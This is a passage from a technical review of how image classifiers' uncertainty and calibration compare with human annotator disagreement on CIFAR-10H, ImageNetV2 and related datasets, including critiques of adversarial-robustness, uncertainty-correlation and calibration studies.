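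| Labels used for further training | Against human votes | On CIFAR-10.1 (v4) |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 0.531 | 0.465 |
| Mixup | 0.448 | 0.425 |
| One soft label per class | 0.386 | 0.404 |
| Human distribution for each image | 0.308 | 0.395 |
| One human vote drawn at random each time | 0.308 | 0.379 |

Training on votes for individual images clearly helped the networks predict what people would say about other images. On the new photographs in CIFAR-10.1, though, most of the benefit came from information about which classes people tend to confuse. Information about which particular images they had disagreed about added little, unless a new vote was drawn each time the network trained on an image.

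### Peterson and colleagues' adversarial tests

Peterson and colleagues then attacked the networks from the second experiment. The first attack, FGSM, works out which direction to change each pixel to increase the network's error, then moves them all in a single step. Accuracy under this attack was:

| Network | One-hot labels | Human label distributions |
|---|---|---|
| VGG | 7% | 8% |
| DenseNet | 17% | 19% |
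| PyramidNet | 22% | 19% |
| ResNet | 15% | 23% |
| ResNext | 25% | 24% |
| Wide ResNet | 24% | 35% |
| ResNet preact | 17% | 29% |
| Shake-Shake | 39% | 39% |

Five of the eight improved, and cross-entropy fell by about half on average. The second attack, PGD, takes many small steps and recalculates the direction each time. It reduced accuracy to 0% with one-hot labels and 1% with human labels.

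Peterson and colleagues concluded that human labels "confer robustness" because PGD raised the networks' loss more slowly and needed more effort. This conclusion seems too strong. A network that is less confident when it is wrong will have a lower loss under attack even if it makes as many errors, and a defence that leaves 1% accuracy hasn't stopped the attack. By comparison, the attack-resistant model that Zhang and Evans tested scored 59.5% because it was trained on attacked images.

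The experiments also don't show that hard images are less robust than easy ones. Peterson and colleagues averaged their results over each test set and didn't divide the images by disagreement, so a gain of two points on ImageNet-Far could have come entirely from images of zebras that everyone would recognize at once. Soft labels change how a network treats all images, not just contested ones, and the class-level labels provided much of the benefit without identifying any contested images.

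A better test would be to train one network on the real human label distributions and another on the same distributions shuffled among images of the same class. Comparing their losses on easy and hard test images would show whether disagreement about particular images matters, and whether it matters more for easy or hard ones.

Collins and colleagues later also found an advantage in using human label distributions, while Cheng and colleagues found that using every vote clearly helped only on contested images. Both studies used ordinary images rather than adversarial ones.

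### When an attack changes what people see

An adversarial attack is supposed to fool the model without changing what the image shows. This assumption can fail on the tiny images of CIFAR-10. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a model that correctly classified 73.71% of the test images under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. This was a record at the time. They then looked at the 2,629 attacked images that the model misclassified.

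Three members of the research team and GPT-4 each labelled the attacked images and rated their confidence as high or low. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. The other 727 images, or 28%, were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the classifier, because the attack had produced a fairly clear picture of another class. Others no longer showed anything recognizable.

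Removing the invalid images raised the model's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. The researchers estimated that people would score about 90% on the full set of attacked images, assuming they correctly classified every image that the model did. Their projections of how robustness improves with more computing power also levelled off near 90%.

The published figures imply that the three people labelled about 64% of these attacked images correctly, and between 85% and 89% of the same images before the attack. CIFAR-10H's annotators matched the original label about 95% of the time across the whole test set. The comparison is rough, because there were only three people and they were recruited differently from CIFAR-10H's annotators, but it suggests that the images on which attacks succeeded were already less clear than average.

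This matters for the hard group because an image near the border between cat and dog probably needs only a small change to cross it for people as well. Invalid images would then be more common in the hard group, and counting them as failures would exaggerate its lack of robustness. The following invented numbers have totals close to the real ones:

| | Easy group | Hard group |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 9,600 | 400 |
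| Correct under attack | 7,200 | 160 |
| Failures on invalid images | 600 | 100 |
| Accuracy, all images | 75.0% | 40.0% |
| Accuracy, invalid images removed | 80.0% | 53.3% |

Removing the invalid images shrinks the gap from 35 points to about 27. However, Bartoldson and colleagues checked only images the model got wrong. Some of the images it got right may also have become unrecognizable, and keeping these while removing the invalid ones it got wrong makes the corrected score slightly too high. A fairer check would show people a random sample of attacked images from each group, whether or not the model got them right.

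Researchers also have to repeat the check for each model, because an attack tailors its changes to the model it targets. Attacks on robust models are particularly likely to fool people, so a list of invalid images made for one model could be wrong for another.

### ImageNetV2 and selection frequency

A new set of photographs is a more natural test of robustness than noise or attacks. Recht and colleagues built one for ImageNet by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They collected candidate images from Flickr, showed people grids of 48 images with a class name, and asked them to select every image that belonged to the class. At least ten people judged each image, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency.

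Selection frequency is related to disagreement but isn't the same thing. Annotators are most divided at a selection frequency of 50%, while at 0% they all agree that the label is wrong.

The researchers made three versions of the new test set, called ImageNetV2, each with 10,000 images. They removed any incorrect images they noticed, and compared models' average accuracy with that on the original validation set:

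| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match ImageNet's selection frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest selection frequencies in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The source and classes were the same every time, so the 14-point range came from how readily people accepted the labels. A researcher who saw only the first row could easily conclude that models can't reliably classify new photographs.

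Recht and colleagues had tried to rule out this explanation. They measured an average selection frequency of 0.71 for the original images and 0.73 for the matched version, so the matched version should have been no harder. They concluded that models have trouble with slightly harder images, but couldn't say what made these images harder.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in the matching. With only about ten annotators per image, some images get a high selection frequency by chance. If 60% of all possible annotators would select an image, at least eight of ten will do so about 17% of the time. The Flickr candidates had gone through less selection than ImageNet's images, so they included more images with lower true frequencies that could score high by chance. Matching on the measured frequencies therefore produced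 a set with lower true frequencies than ImageNet's.

Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching coins. If someone flips a pile of fair coins ten times each and keeps those that always land heads, the chosen coins will look the same as coins rigged to land heads. Another round of flips would reveal the difference.

In that second round, new annotators saw grids that mixed old and new images, and 40 people judged each image. ImageNet's average selection frequency was now 85.2%, compared with 80.7% for the matched version of ImageNetV2. Adjusting for this difference shrank the average accuracy drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Correcting for the remaining noise in the 40 votes reduced it to 3.6 points, with a margin of error of 1.5. So about 8 of the 11.7 points came from images whose labels people accepted less readily.

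Using the same measured votes to match two image sources can therefore create a false robustness gap, even if the annotators and the question are identical. Here too, the researcher needs a separate set of votes to check that the groups are equally difficult. Engstrom and colleagues also show that noisy votes put some images in the wrong difficulty group. This makes accuracy look too high on images with low selection frequency and too low on those with high selection frequency, so the true gap between easy and hard images is probably wider than the measured one.

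For CIFAR-10, by contrast, the drop in accuracy on Recht and colleagues' new test images doesn't seem to come from the images being harder for people. Models scored 3 to 15 points lower on the new images, but people did about equally well on the old and new images that were hardest for models.

### Several labels, wrong labels and new sources

Part of the ImageNetV2 drop may come from how predictions are scored. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, tested 315 models, which lost roughly 6 to 14 points when scored against the original labels. When any valid label was accepted, the models lost 0 to 11 points, and 78 of them lost less than one point. They argue that most of the apparent loss of robustness comes from images with several correct labels, which make up about 48% of ImageNetV2 but 16% of ImageNet.

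Those two percentages aren't comparable, though. The first comes from a separate relabelling, *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024), and the second from ImageNet-ReaL, which seems to miss many valid labels. An earlier study that Anzaku and colleagues cite relabelled 1,000 images from each dataset and found several labels on 34.4% and 30.0% of them. Accepting more labels per image automatically raises accuracy, so relabelling ImageNetV2 by a looser standard than ImageNet could shrink the accuracy drop without explaining it. Engstrom and colleagues' explanation is stronger because the same people judged both sets of images.

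New test sets also have label errors. Volkov and colleagues looked at images on which two very different models agreed. The models' shared answer differed from the dataset's label on 11.15% of these images in ImageNetV2, but was wrong by the corrected labels on only 4.74% in ImageNet. Volkov and colleagues attribute the difference to bad labels, which would mean at least 436 mislabelled images in ImageNetV2. This estimate assumes that the models are equally reliable on both sets, which is doubtful if the new images are harder.

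Wrong labels are a worse problem in test sets made from images that models misclassified. Guo estimates that about 36% of the images in ImageNet-Hard have a wrong label. A low score on such a set, or on a hard group drawn from it, may have little to do with robustness.

Mayo and colleagues' viewing times provide the closest thing to a direct comparison of robustness by human difficulty. From ImageNet to ObjectNet, ResNet-50's accuracy fell 14 points on images that people recognized after viewing them for 17 milliseconds and 38 points on images that needed ten seconds. The relative drops were 15% and 58%, and the drop on the probit scale was also larger for the harder images (0.99 compared with 0.74). A large CLIP model lost only 1.5 and 3.8 points, and the second drop is small enough to be due to chance. Whether a model loses more accuracy on hard images may therefore depend on how it was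 trained.

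## Testing whether a model's uncertainty rises where people disagree

Researchers give each image one score for the classifier's uncertainty and another for the annotators' disagreement, then check whether the two scores rise together.

### Uncertainty scores and rank correlation

Suppose two models look at the blurry animal. The simplest uncertainty scores are one minus the top confidence and the entropy of the predicted probabilities:

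| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Dog | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| One minus top confidence | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.325 | 0.611 | 0.673 |

Disagreement between several models is another possible score. The models' individual entropies average 0.468 nats, and the entropy of their averaged probabilities is 0.673 nats. The difference of 0.205 nats measures their disagreement. The same calculation separates each person's own doubt from disagreement between people in the CIFAR-10S answers. For models, researchers usually interpret the 0.468 as aleatoric uncertainty and the 0.205 as epistemic, on the theory that more training data would bring the models into agreement.

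Researchers usually compare a model's uncertainty with disagreement in human votes by rank correlation, which uses only the order of the scores. If four images have model uncertainties of 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.60 and human entropies of 0, 0.10, 0.17 and 0.65, the images are in the same order on both measures, so the correlation is 1.

Now suppose the first two images both have a human entropy of zero. They share a rank of 1.5 in the human ranking, but the model still ranks them first and second, so the correlation falls to 0.95 even though the model put no images in the wrong order. In ImageNet ReaL-H, the 25,111 images that nobody reviewed all score zero, and these ties alone limit the correlation to about 0.93.

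Accidental clicks matter much more than ties. If 10% of a dataset's images were contested and votes on the other 90% differed only because of accidental clicks, an ideal model would rank every contested image above every clear one. But it couldn't predict the accidental clicks, so its ranking of the clear images would be unrelated to their ranking by annotator disagreement. Even if it ordered the contested images perfectly, its overall rank correlation would be only about 0.27. With 20% contested images, it would be about 0.49.

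People don't reproduce each other's rankings perfectly either. Collins and colleagues obtained entropies from about six new annotators per image, and these had a correlation of 0.596 with the entropies in CIFAR-10H. It is more sensible to judge a model's correlation against 0.596 than against 1, although the new annotators answered a different question and mostly saw hard images.

### Eighteen methods on ImageNet

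Mucsányi and colleagues compared 19 methods of estimating uncertainty. They tested 18 of them on ImageNet, leaving out one that had memory and stability problems there. They used the same network design, ResNet-50, for all 18 and ran each with five random seeds.

The baseline was an ordinary classifier. Other methods included a deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of separately trained networks, and MC dropout, which runs one network many times with random parts switched off. Some methods produce many sets of probabilities per image, which can be reduced to one uncertainty score in several ways. The researchers tried up to fourteen of these ways and kept the best one for each task, so the results slightly overstate the methods' performance.

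For almost all the methods, the model's uncertainty had a rank correlation between 0.37 and 0.46 with the human entropies from ImageNet ReaL-H. So the models tended to be more uncertain where people disagreed, but the more elaborate methods improved little on the ordinary classifier, and some did worse.

Part of that correlation probably comes from the unreviewed images, which have a human entropy of zero and tend to be easy for classifiers. Suppose a model is more uncertain about a reviewed image than an unreviewed one 75% of the time, but its uncertainty among the reviewed images is unrelated to the votes. If half the images are reviewed and people disagree on 60% of those, the correlation over the whole dataset would still be about 0.28. Reporting the correlation for the reviewed images alone would remove this effect.

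### Why the Mahalanobis method is an exception

The Mahalanobis method, one of the 18, had almost no correlation with human entropy, but it was the best at distinguishing clean images from those corrupted at the second of five severity levels.

The method doesn't use the classifier's probabilities. It works like this:

1. In several layers of the network, find the average internal representation of the training images in each class.
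2. For a new image, change the pixels very slightly, in a direction that makes normal and abnormal images easier to tell apart.
3. Measure how far the image's representation is from the nearest class average in each layer.
4. Combine the distances from all the layers, using weights learned from a mixture of clean and corrupted images.

The method detects unusual pictures, but annotators can also disagree about ordinary ones. A sharp photograph of a desk and a monitor is a normal ImageNet picture, so its distance should be small even though its entropy in ReaL-H may be high. A noisy photograph of a school bus should have a large distance even if everyone can see the bus.

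Mucsányi and colleagues consider the lack of correlation a strength. They wanted two scores, one that follows only aleatoric uncertainty and one that follows only epistemic uncertainty. The standard method splits uncertainty into average entropy and disagreement among models, but it barely separated the two kinds. For the twelve methods they could test this way, the two parts had a rank correlation of at least 0.78 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve.

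Some overlap is unavoidable because ambiguous images are rare in the training data, so models learn less about them. The researchers estimated that this would explain a correlation of at most 0.45. The Mahalanobis score and the ordinary classifier's uncertainty had a correlation of only 0.15, so the researchers suggest using those two together.

This result is promising but narrow. A random number would also be uncorrelated with human entropy, so the Mahalanobis score is interesting only because it also detects corruption well. However, it was the only method trained on corrupted images of the severity used in the test. Ensembles overtook it at the third severity level, and it did worse than the ordinary classifier at the fourth and fifth. Corruption is also an imperfect stand-in for epistemic uncertainty because it can add aleatoric uncertainty too, as when heavy blur makes a horse indistinguishable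 from a deer.

### Different rankings on CIFAR-10

The researchers repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 with a different network and the votes from CIFAR-10H. The Mahalanobis method again detected corruption best. But correctness prediction, which adds an output to the network and trains it to estimate whether the top prediction is right, matched human entropy best on average. Two methods that had done worse than the ordinary classifier on ImageNet were among the best here.

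Across all combinations of methods and ways of condensing their outputs, the rankings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had a correlation of 0.084. A good result on CIFAR-10H is therefore poor evidence that a method will follow human disagreement on ImageNet. Mucsányi and colleagues attribute the low correlation partly to differences in how the two sets of human labels were collected. Another likely reason is that most methods scored within 0.09 of each other on ImageNet, so small random differences could easily reorder them.

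### Eight models and the votes in CIFAR-10H

Singh and Pakrashi reached a more pessimistic conclusion in September 2026. They trained eight models from three families on CIFAR-10's original labels and compared the models' uncertainty with the entropy of the human votes. The rank correlations for single models ranged from 0.24 for one ResNet to 0.35 for the larger of two MobileNets. Averaging the entropies of all eight models raised the correlation only to 0.363.

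They also sorted the images by whether the annotators were unanimous and whether the models' top predictions were:

| | Models agree | Models disagree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agree | 3,310 | 255 | 3,565 |
| Annotators disagree | 5,044 | 1,391 | 6,435 |
| Total | 8,354 | 1,646 | 10,000 |

People and models match on 47% of the dataset, made up of 3,310 images where both agree and 1,391 where both disagree. Singh and Pakrashi are most worried about the 5,044 images on which only people disagree. They say that in these cases people would see ambiguity and ask for expert review, but the models "decide confidently". They conclude that nobody should assume model uncertainty is trustworthy for high-stakes decisions.

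The 47% match between annotators and models is better than it seems. Annotators were unanimous on 36% of images and models on 84%, so the highest possible match was 52%, which would have required annotators to disagree on every image where the models disagreed. If annotator and model disagreement had been unrelated, the match would have been about 40%.

More seriously, the table compares different kinds of votes. If all eight models gave the blurry animal the probabilities that people's votes imply, 60% cat and 40% dog, each model's top prediction would be cat. The models would count as unanimous, while the 51 annotators would almost certainly be divided. Even models that matched people perfectly would therefore add this image to the 5,044. It would be fairer to draw random votes from the models' probabilities or to compare the probabilities directly.

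### The 0.95 confidence threshold

Singh and Pakrashi's other test does use the probabilities. They kept the 84.0% of images on which the eight models' top confidence averaged above 0.95. On these images, normalised entropy averaged only 0.009 for the models' votes but 0.057 for the human votes. They conclude that a confidence threshold removes little human ambiguity.

A disagreement of 0.057 is small. One dissenter among 51 annotators gives 0.042, and two who choose the same class give 0.072. If every image were perfectly clear and annotators misclicked 2% of the time, the average would be about 0.042. At 1.6%, it would be about 0.034. So more than half of the human disagreement above the threshold could be accidental.

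The threshold also separates the images better than the researchers suggest. The average human entropy over the whole dataset is 0.075, which implies an average of about 0.17 for the 16% of images below the threshold, three times the average for those above it.

### What survives a stricter cut-off

Most of the 6,435 contested images have an entropy well below the dataset's average of 0.075, so many probably have a single dissenter. Collins and colleagues used a stricter cut-off of at least 0.25 nats (0.109 on the normalised scale), which only 886 images meet. With that cut-off, the group on which only people disagree would shrink from 5,044 images to at most 886, or from half of the dataset to less than 9%.

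The true number would be lower because the models disagree on some of those 886 images. If they disagreed at the same rate as on all contested images, about 690 would remain. If models disagree more often on strongly contested images, which seems likely, fewer would remain.

Still, some images that really do divide people get the same top prediction from all eight models. Singh and Pakrashi's plot of the individual images shows this unanimity at every level of human disagreement. But the counts don't establish that half of the dataset consists of images that divide people but not the models.

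Most of the models misclassified only 8 of the 5,044 images, an error rate of 0.16%. If the goal is to predict CIFAR-10's original labels, the models' high confidence on the 5,044 images was justified, and sending all of them to an expert would waste a lot of the expert's time.

Singh and Pakrashi anticipate this objection and reply that it works only where the correct labels are known, whereas people rely on uncertainty estimates where they aren't. The correct label is indeed unknown for any single image in deployment. But a test set is meant to estimate how often a model will be right on similar images without labels, and 8 errors in 5,044 is strong evidence that it usually will be.

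Their reply is more convincing when the new images come from another source, since the error rate may not carry over. It is also convincing when there may be no single correct label. For example, if half of a group of doctors see a tumour in a scan and half don't, the patient would want to know, even if the model's answer matches the recorded label.

### Weak correlations and the effect of soft labels

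Mendes and colleagues expected a strong link between human and model uncertainty but didn't find one. They tested six methods on CIFAR-10H, CIFAR-N and ImageNet-16H, the set of distorted photographs, and trained each with ten random seeds. Unlike the other two studies, this one used the Pearson correlation, which depends on the values of the entropies and not just their order, so its numbers aren't directly comparable with those above.

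| Method | CIFAR-10H | CIFAR-N | ImageNet-16H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, with MC dropout | 0.22 | 0.003 | 0.34 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.21 | 0.005 | 0.35 |
| Isotonic regression (adjusts confidence after training) | 0.24 | 0.004 | 0.35 |
| DEUP (predicts the model's own error) | 0.06 | 0.003 | 0.02 |
| Training with some human soft labels | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.47 |

The two remaining methods, which change how the model is trained, gave much the same results as ordinary training.

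The correlations between model uncertainty and human disagreement on CIFAR-10H and ImageNet-16H were weak but statistically significant, so Mendes and colleagues go too far in concluding that there is no significant correlation. On ImageNet-16H, some of the correlation presumably comes from the image distortion, which makes both people and models less certain.

The correlation of 0.003 for CIFAR-N is strangely low. A low correlation is expected with only a few votes per image, but probably not one this low, because even three votes can separate many clear images from contested ones. The votes may have been matched to the wrong images, which is worth checking.

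The researchers also looked at three groups of images: "easy" ones that both people and the model got right, "medium" ones that only people got right, and "difficult" ones that people got wrong. They saw no pattern across the groups, but on both CIFAR-10H and ImageNet-16H the correlation was lowest in the medium group for all six methods. With ordinary training on CIFAR-10H, it was 0.21 for easy images, 0.03 for medium and 0.24 for difficult. When a model fails on an image people recognize, its uncertainty apparently has little relation to theirs. The figures for difficult images in CIFAR-10H mean very little, however, because by Guo's count that group can contain at most about 80 images.

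Training with human soft labels produced the highest correlation on all three datasets. This makes sense because one-hot labels contain no information about which images people disagreed on. The paper doesn't specify which images the added soft labels came from. If any were also test images, the reported gains would be too large.

### Comparing the probabilities themselves

A model can rank images perfectly by how much people disagree about them and still be badly overconfident. If its confidence is 99.9% on clear images and 99.8% on contested ones, the rank correlation may be high even though the model is almost certain about images that people label differently. Some studies therefore measure how closely the model's probabilities match the human label distribution.

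Tran and colleagues tested this in 2022 using the KL divergence. Their largest vision model had about 325 million parameters. Their additions included a heteroscedastic last layer, which adds random noise to the class scores and averages the resulting probabilities. The network learns how much noise to add for each image, so it can spread its probabilities more widely when an image is ambiguous.

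Models with this layer matched the human labels better than an ordinary model did. Plex, which combined the layer with an efficient form of ensembling, came second on ImageNet ReaL-H to a deep ensemble that needed more compute, but it did less well on CIFAR-10H.

The ReaL-H result is hard to interpret because the unreviewed images, which make up half of the dataset, have one-hot labels. For these images, the KL divergence is −ln q, where q is the probability the model gives to the original label, so the measure rewards confidence in that label, as ordinary training does. An improvement in the overall average could come entirely from these images.

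In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (May 2026), Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues tried to bring models' uncertainty closer to people's without using any human soft labels. They trained joint energy-based models, in which one network learns both to predict an image's label and to estimate how probable the image itself is, given what the training images look like. A mixing setting controls how much each task counts, from 0 (only label prediction) to 1 (only image probability).

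The researchers trained models on CIFAR-10 at settings from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with three seeds for each. They then measured the cross-entropy between the models' probabilities and the votes in CIFAR-10H. The match was best at a setting of 0.8, where the cross-entropy was lowest. They tentatively suggest that people disagree more about images that are unlike most others, and that the second task teaches a model to detect such images.

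Models can do better than the human ceiling of 0.55 nats given by Chang Ortega and colleagues, which is the cross-entropy between separate groups of annotators. The lowest cross-entropy any model could reach is the average entropy of the human votes, about 0.17 nats. Even the networks that Peterson and colleagues trained further on one-hot labels averaged less than 0.55. The cross-entropy between small groups of people is high because the measure heavily penalizes any class that one group chose and the other didn't.

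A lower cross-entropy also doesn't prove that a model's uncertainty rises where people disagree, because an overconfident model can improve its score by lowering its confidence on every image by a similar amount. One could rule this out by adjusting every model's overall confidence in the same way before comparing cross-entropies, and by reporting rank correlations alongside them.

### Is disagreement a fair reference for aleatoric uncertainty?

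All these comparisons treat the human votes as a reference, and several treat them as a direct measure of aleatoric uncertainty. The best argument for doing so is that some images lack the information needed to identify what they show. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Oh (2023), in *Probabilistic Contrastive Learning Recovers the Correct Aleatoric Uncertainty of Ambiguous Inputs*, point out that blur, low resolution and hidden parts all destroy information. Several animals could have produced the same blurry picture, and nobody can tell from the pixels which one did. Annotators therefore have to guess, and their guesses differ.

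To represent this uncertainty, the researchers trained networks to give each image a range of possible positions in an internal space instead of a single point. They proved that this method recovers the true range under certain assumptions, and found that the range's width was consistent with annotator disagreement in CIFAR-10H. One assumption is that the possible positions cluster around a single point, which is reasonable for an image that could show either of two similar animals but less so for a speck that could be a bird or an airplane.

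This argument suits CIFAR-10H fairly well, at least for large splits. Mendes and colleagues agree that people's epistemic uncertainty about everyday objects is probably low, but they say that the entropy of the votes measures total uncertainty. Mucsányi and colleagues acknowledge that the exact amount of disagreement is noisy.

ImageNet ReaL-H is a much weaker reference, because annotators may disagree about a snake that a model can identify. The test would then penalize the model for being confident in a correct answer.

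Some of the 0.37 to 0.46 correlation on ImageNet may come from images with several objects. If a photograph shows both a desk and a monitor, a model can't predict which one the original label names, so it should divide its probability between them. The ReaL-H label also divides its probability between them, so the two scores agree even if no annotator was in doubt about the picture.

A model trained on the original labels learns to predict those labels, while the votes measure what a crowd would answer. The two distributions can differ even for a perfect model with unlimited training data, so a low correlation between the model's uncertainty and human disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that the uncertainty is wrong. A low correlation is a much fairer criticism of a model meant to predict when people will disagree than of one meant to predict the original label.

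The precautions for comparing easy and hard groups, such as matching classes and using a strict cut-off, would improve this test too. Researchers also need a realistic ceiling for the correlation, which they could estimate by splitting each image's votes in half at random and correlating the entropies of the two halves. If that correlation is 0.4, a model's correlation with either half can't be expected to be much above 0.63, the square root of 0.4. Comparing the model with a second group of people who answer the same question about the same images would be better still.

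## Measuring calibration on easy and hard images

Researchers also measure calibration, because a rank correlation can't show whether a model's confidence is too high or too low. On images that annotators disagree about, the result depends heavily on the labels researchers use. The standard measure can give a bad score to a model that reproduces the annotators' votes exactly, and a nearly perfect score to one that ignores them.

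### Expected calibration error, Brier score and temperature scaling

To measure calibration, researchers usually sort predictions into bins by confidence, such as 90% to 100%, and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average difference, weighted by the number of images in each bin:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of images in bin m and n is the total. Suppose a model makes 800 predictions with an average confidence of 98%, of which 95% are right, and 200 with an average confidence of 70%, of which 74% are right. Its ECE is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 = 3.2 percentage points.

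ECE uses only the top prediction, and it needs a label that makes that prediction right or wrong. The Brier score uses the probabilities of all the classes, so it can compare them directly with a human label distribution. For one image it is

Brier score = Σ (f(c) − p(c))²

where f(c) is the model's probability for class c and p(c) is the share of annotators who chose it. The score for a test set is the average over its images, and lower is better. If annotators split 60–40 between cat and dog, a model that gives cat 99% and dog 1% scores 0.39² + 0.39² = 0.304, and a model that gives them 60% and 40% scores 0. Against a one-hot label for cat, the same two models would score 0.0002 and 0.32.

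Temperature scaling is the most widely used way to improve calibration after training. A classifier first produces a raw score z for each class, then converts the scores to probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every raw score by one number T before the conversion:

probability of class c = e^(z꜀/T) / Σ e^(zₖ/T)

Suppose the raw scores are 4.6 for cat and 0 for dog, and the other classes are negligible. The model gives cat 99% with T = 1, 91% with T = 2, and 60% with T at about 11.3. The order of the classes never changes, so accuracy stays the same. Researchers usually choose the T that minimizes the average of −ln p over some held-out images, where p is the probability the model gives to an image's label.

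The same temperature applies to every image, though, so the fitted value is always a compromise. A temperature that suits the most contested images would make confidence far too low on clear ones. If a clear image has raw scores of 7 and 0, its confidence is 99.9% with T = 1 but only 65% with T = 11.3.

### A 60–40 split scored against the majority

Take 100 images like the blurry animal, all with votes split 60 to 40 in favour of cat. One model reports 60% for cat on every image, and another reports 99%. Both predict the majority label every time, so both have an accuracy of 100%:

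| Confidence in cat | ECE against majority labels | ECE against labels drawn from the votes |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 points (underconfident) | 0 |
| 99% | 1 point (underconfident) | 39 points (overconfident) |

For the last column, each image's label is the answer of one randomly chosen annotator. About 60 of the 100 images are then labeled cat and 40 dog, so predicting cat is right about 60% of the time.

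The zero holds only on average. With 100 images, the number of cat labels will typically be off by a few, and ECE counts a deviation in either direction as an error. Even the 60% model would get an ECE of about 4 points in a typical draw, and averaging the ECE over many draws wouldn't help. It is better to use the vote shares as the accuracy. If 60% of annotators chose the predicted class, the prediction counts as 60% right.

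Using CIFAR-10's original labels instead of majority labels doesn't solve the problem. Guo counted only about 80 images where the two differ, so the original labels behave like majority votes rather than the answers of randomly chosen individuals.

### Entropy, ranking and distribution error

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that a classifier should count as perfectly calibrated if it predicts the human label distribution for every example. Such a classifier always agrees with the majority, so its accuracy is 100%, but its confidence is below 100% wherever people disagree. It therefore counts as miscalibrated under ECE. To get a perfect ECE, it would have to move its probabilities away from the human label distribution.

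Sevetlidis reports the same effect on images. The human label distribution on CIFAR-10H has a KL divergence and a Brier score of zero because it is being compared with itself, but its ECE is 4.41%. Since its accuracy is 100%, the ECE equals 100% minus the average share of the most popular class.

Baan and colleagues proposed three replacements, which need several annotators per example but no bins:

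- **Entropy error** is the entropy of the model's probabilities minus the entropy of the votes. It shows whether the model is as undecided as people are.
- **Ranking score** is the share of examples for which the model puts all the classes in the same order as the votes do.
- **Distribution error** is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the vote shares. It runs from 0 to 1.

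For a 60–40 split between cat and dog, three possible outputs give these results:

| Output (cat, dog) | Entropy error (nats) | Same ranking | Distribution error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 40% | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| 99%, 1% | −0.617 | Yes | 0.39 |
| 40%, 60% | 0 | No | 0.20 |

Distribution error is the only one of the three measures for which zero means that the probabilities match. The ranking score would also need changes for CIFAR-10H. Most images there have no votes for most of the ten classes, so those classes tie for last place, and Baan and colleagues ignore ties.

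Their experiments are on language, not images. They used ChaosNLI, in which 100 people per example judged whether one sentence makes another definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Given that an elderly woman "crafts a design on a loom", for instance, people split 35–31–34 on whether she is sewing. The researchers tested RoBERTa, a language model, on one part of the dataset:

| | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, temperature-scaled | Human label distribution |
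|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Average size of entropy error | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Ranking score | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1 |
| Average distribution error | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |

Temperature scaling almost eliminates miscalibration as measured by expected calibration error (ECE), and the human label distribution has the worst ECE of the three. But temperature scaling hardly improves distribution error. It reduces the number of very large errors, but also the number of examples on which the model matches people almost perfectly, as one would expect from a method that flattens all the probabilities by the same rule.

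To find out what a realistic best result would look like, the researchers also built predictors from 20 of the 100 votes for each example. RoBERTa's errors stretched much further than theirs, with or without temperature scaling. (This comparison is a little generous to people, because the 20 votes were also among the 100 used for scoring.)

The argument against majority labels seems right to methodologists who want a model to predict human answers, but it depends on the disagreement being real. Baan and colleagues acknowledge that real disagreement is hard to separate from careless answers, and that one group's votes may not hold for another group.

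### When a single label is the better target

If an image has one correct answer and annotators disagree because they don't know it, the vote shares measure their knowledge. Suppose each annotator has a 60% chance of telling two similar snakes apart, independently of the others. The majority of 51 annotators will be right about 93% of the time. A model that has learned the difference and is justifiably 99% confident in the correct species will look 39 points overconfident when compared with the vote shares. Majority labels measure its calibration much more accurately in this case.

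This works only if the annotators make their mistakes independently. When most people make the same mistake, as they might with the sidewinder, a specialist has to provide the label.

*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) treats annotators as fallible in this way. One test merges the CIFAR-10N classes into two, animal and vehicle, and checks a CLIP model's confidence against the original labels as the reference. It also scores the same predictions against the plain votes and against votes corrected for annotators' errors. The original labels are a sensible reference because someone who calls a truck an animal has almost certainly misclicked. If 3% of answers were such misclicks, a perfect model with 100% confidence would look 3 points overconfident against the plain votes.

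The right target sometimes depends on the purpose. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026) gives the example of a digit that somebody wrote as a 7 but most other people see as a 1. The correct label is "7" for a program that sorts mail, because it should recover what the writer meant, but a program that predicts how readers will interpret the digit should use the annotators' votes.

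### Fitting the temperature to the votes

For ambiguous images, Tao and colleagues draw one label per image from its votes, calculate ECE with those labels, and average the result over 100 draws. They argue that this measures the overconfidence a user would experience if the answer came from one randomly chosen annotator.

They tested two accurate classifiers on CIFAR-10H, with one half of the images for fitting and the other for evaluation:

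| Method | Fitted to | ECE, ResNet-50 | ECE, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | – | 4.97% | 4.99% |
| Temperature scaling | Majority labels | 4.29% | 4.48% |
| Dirichlet calibration | Majority labels | 4.46% | 4.70% |
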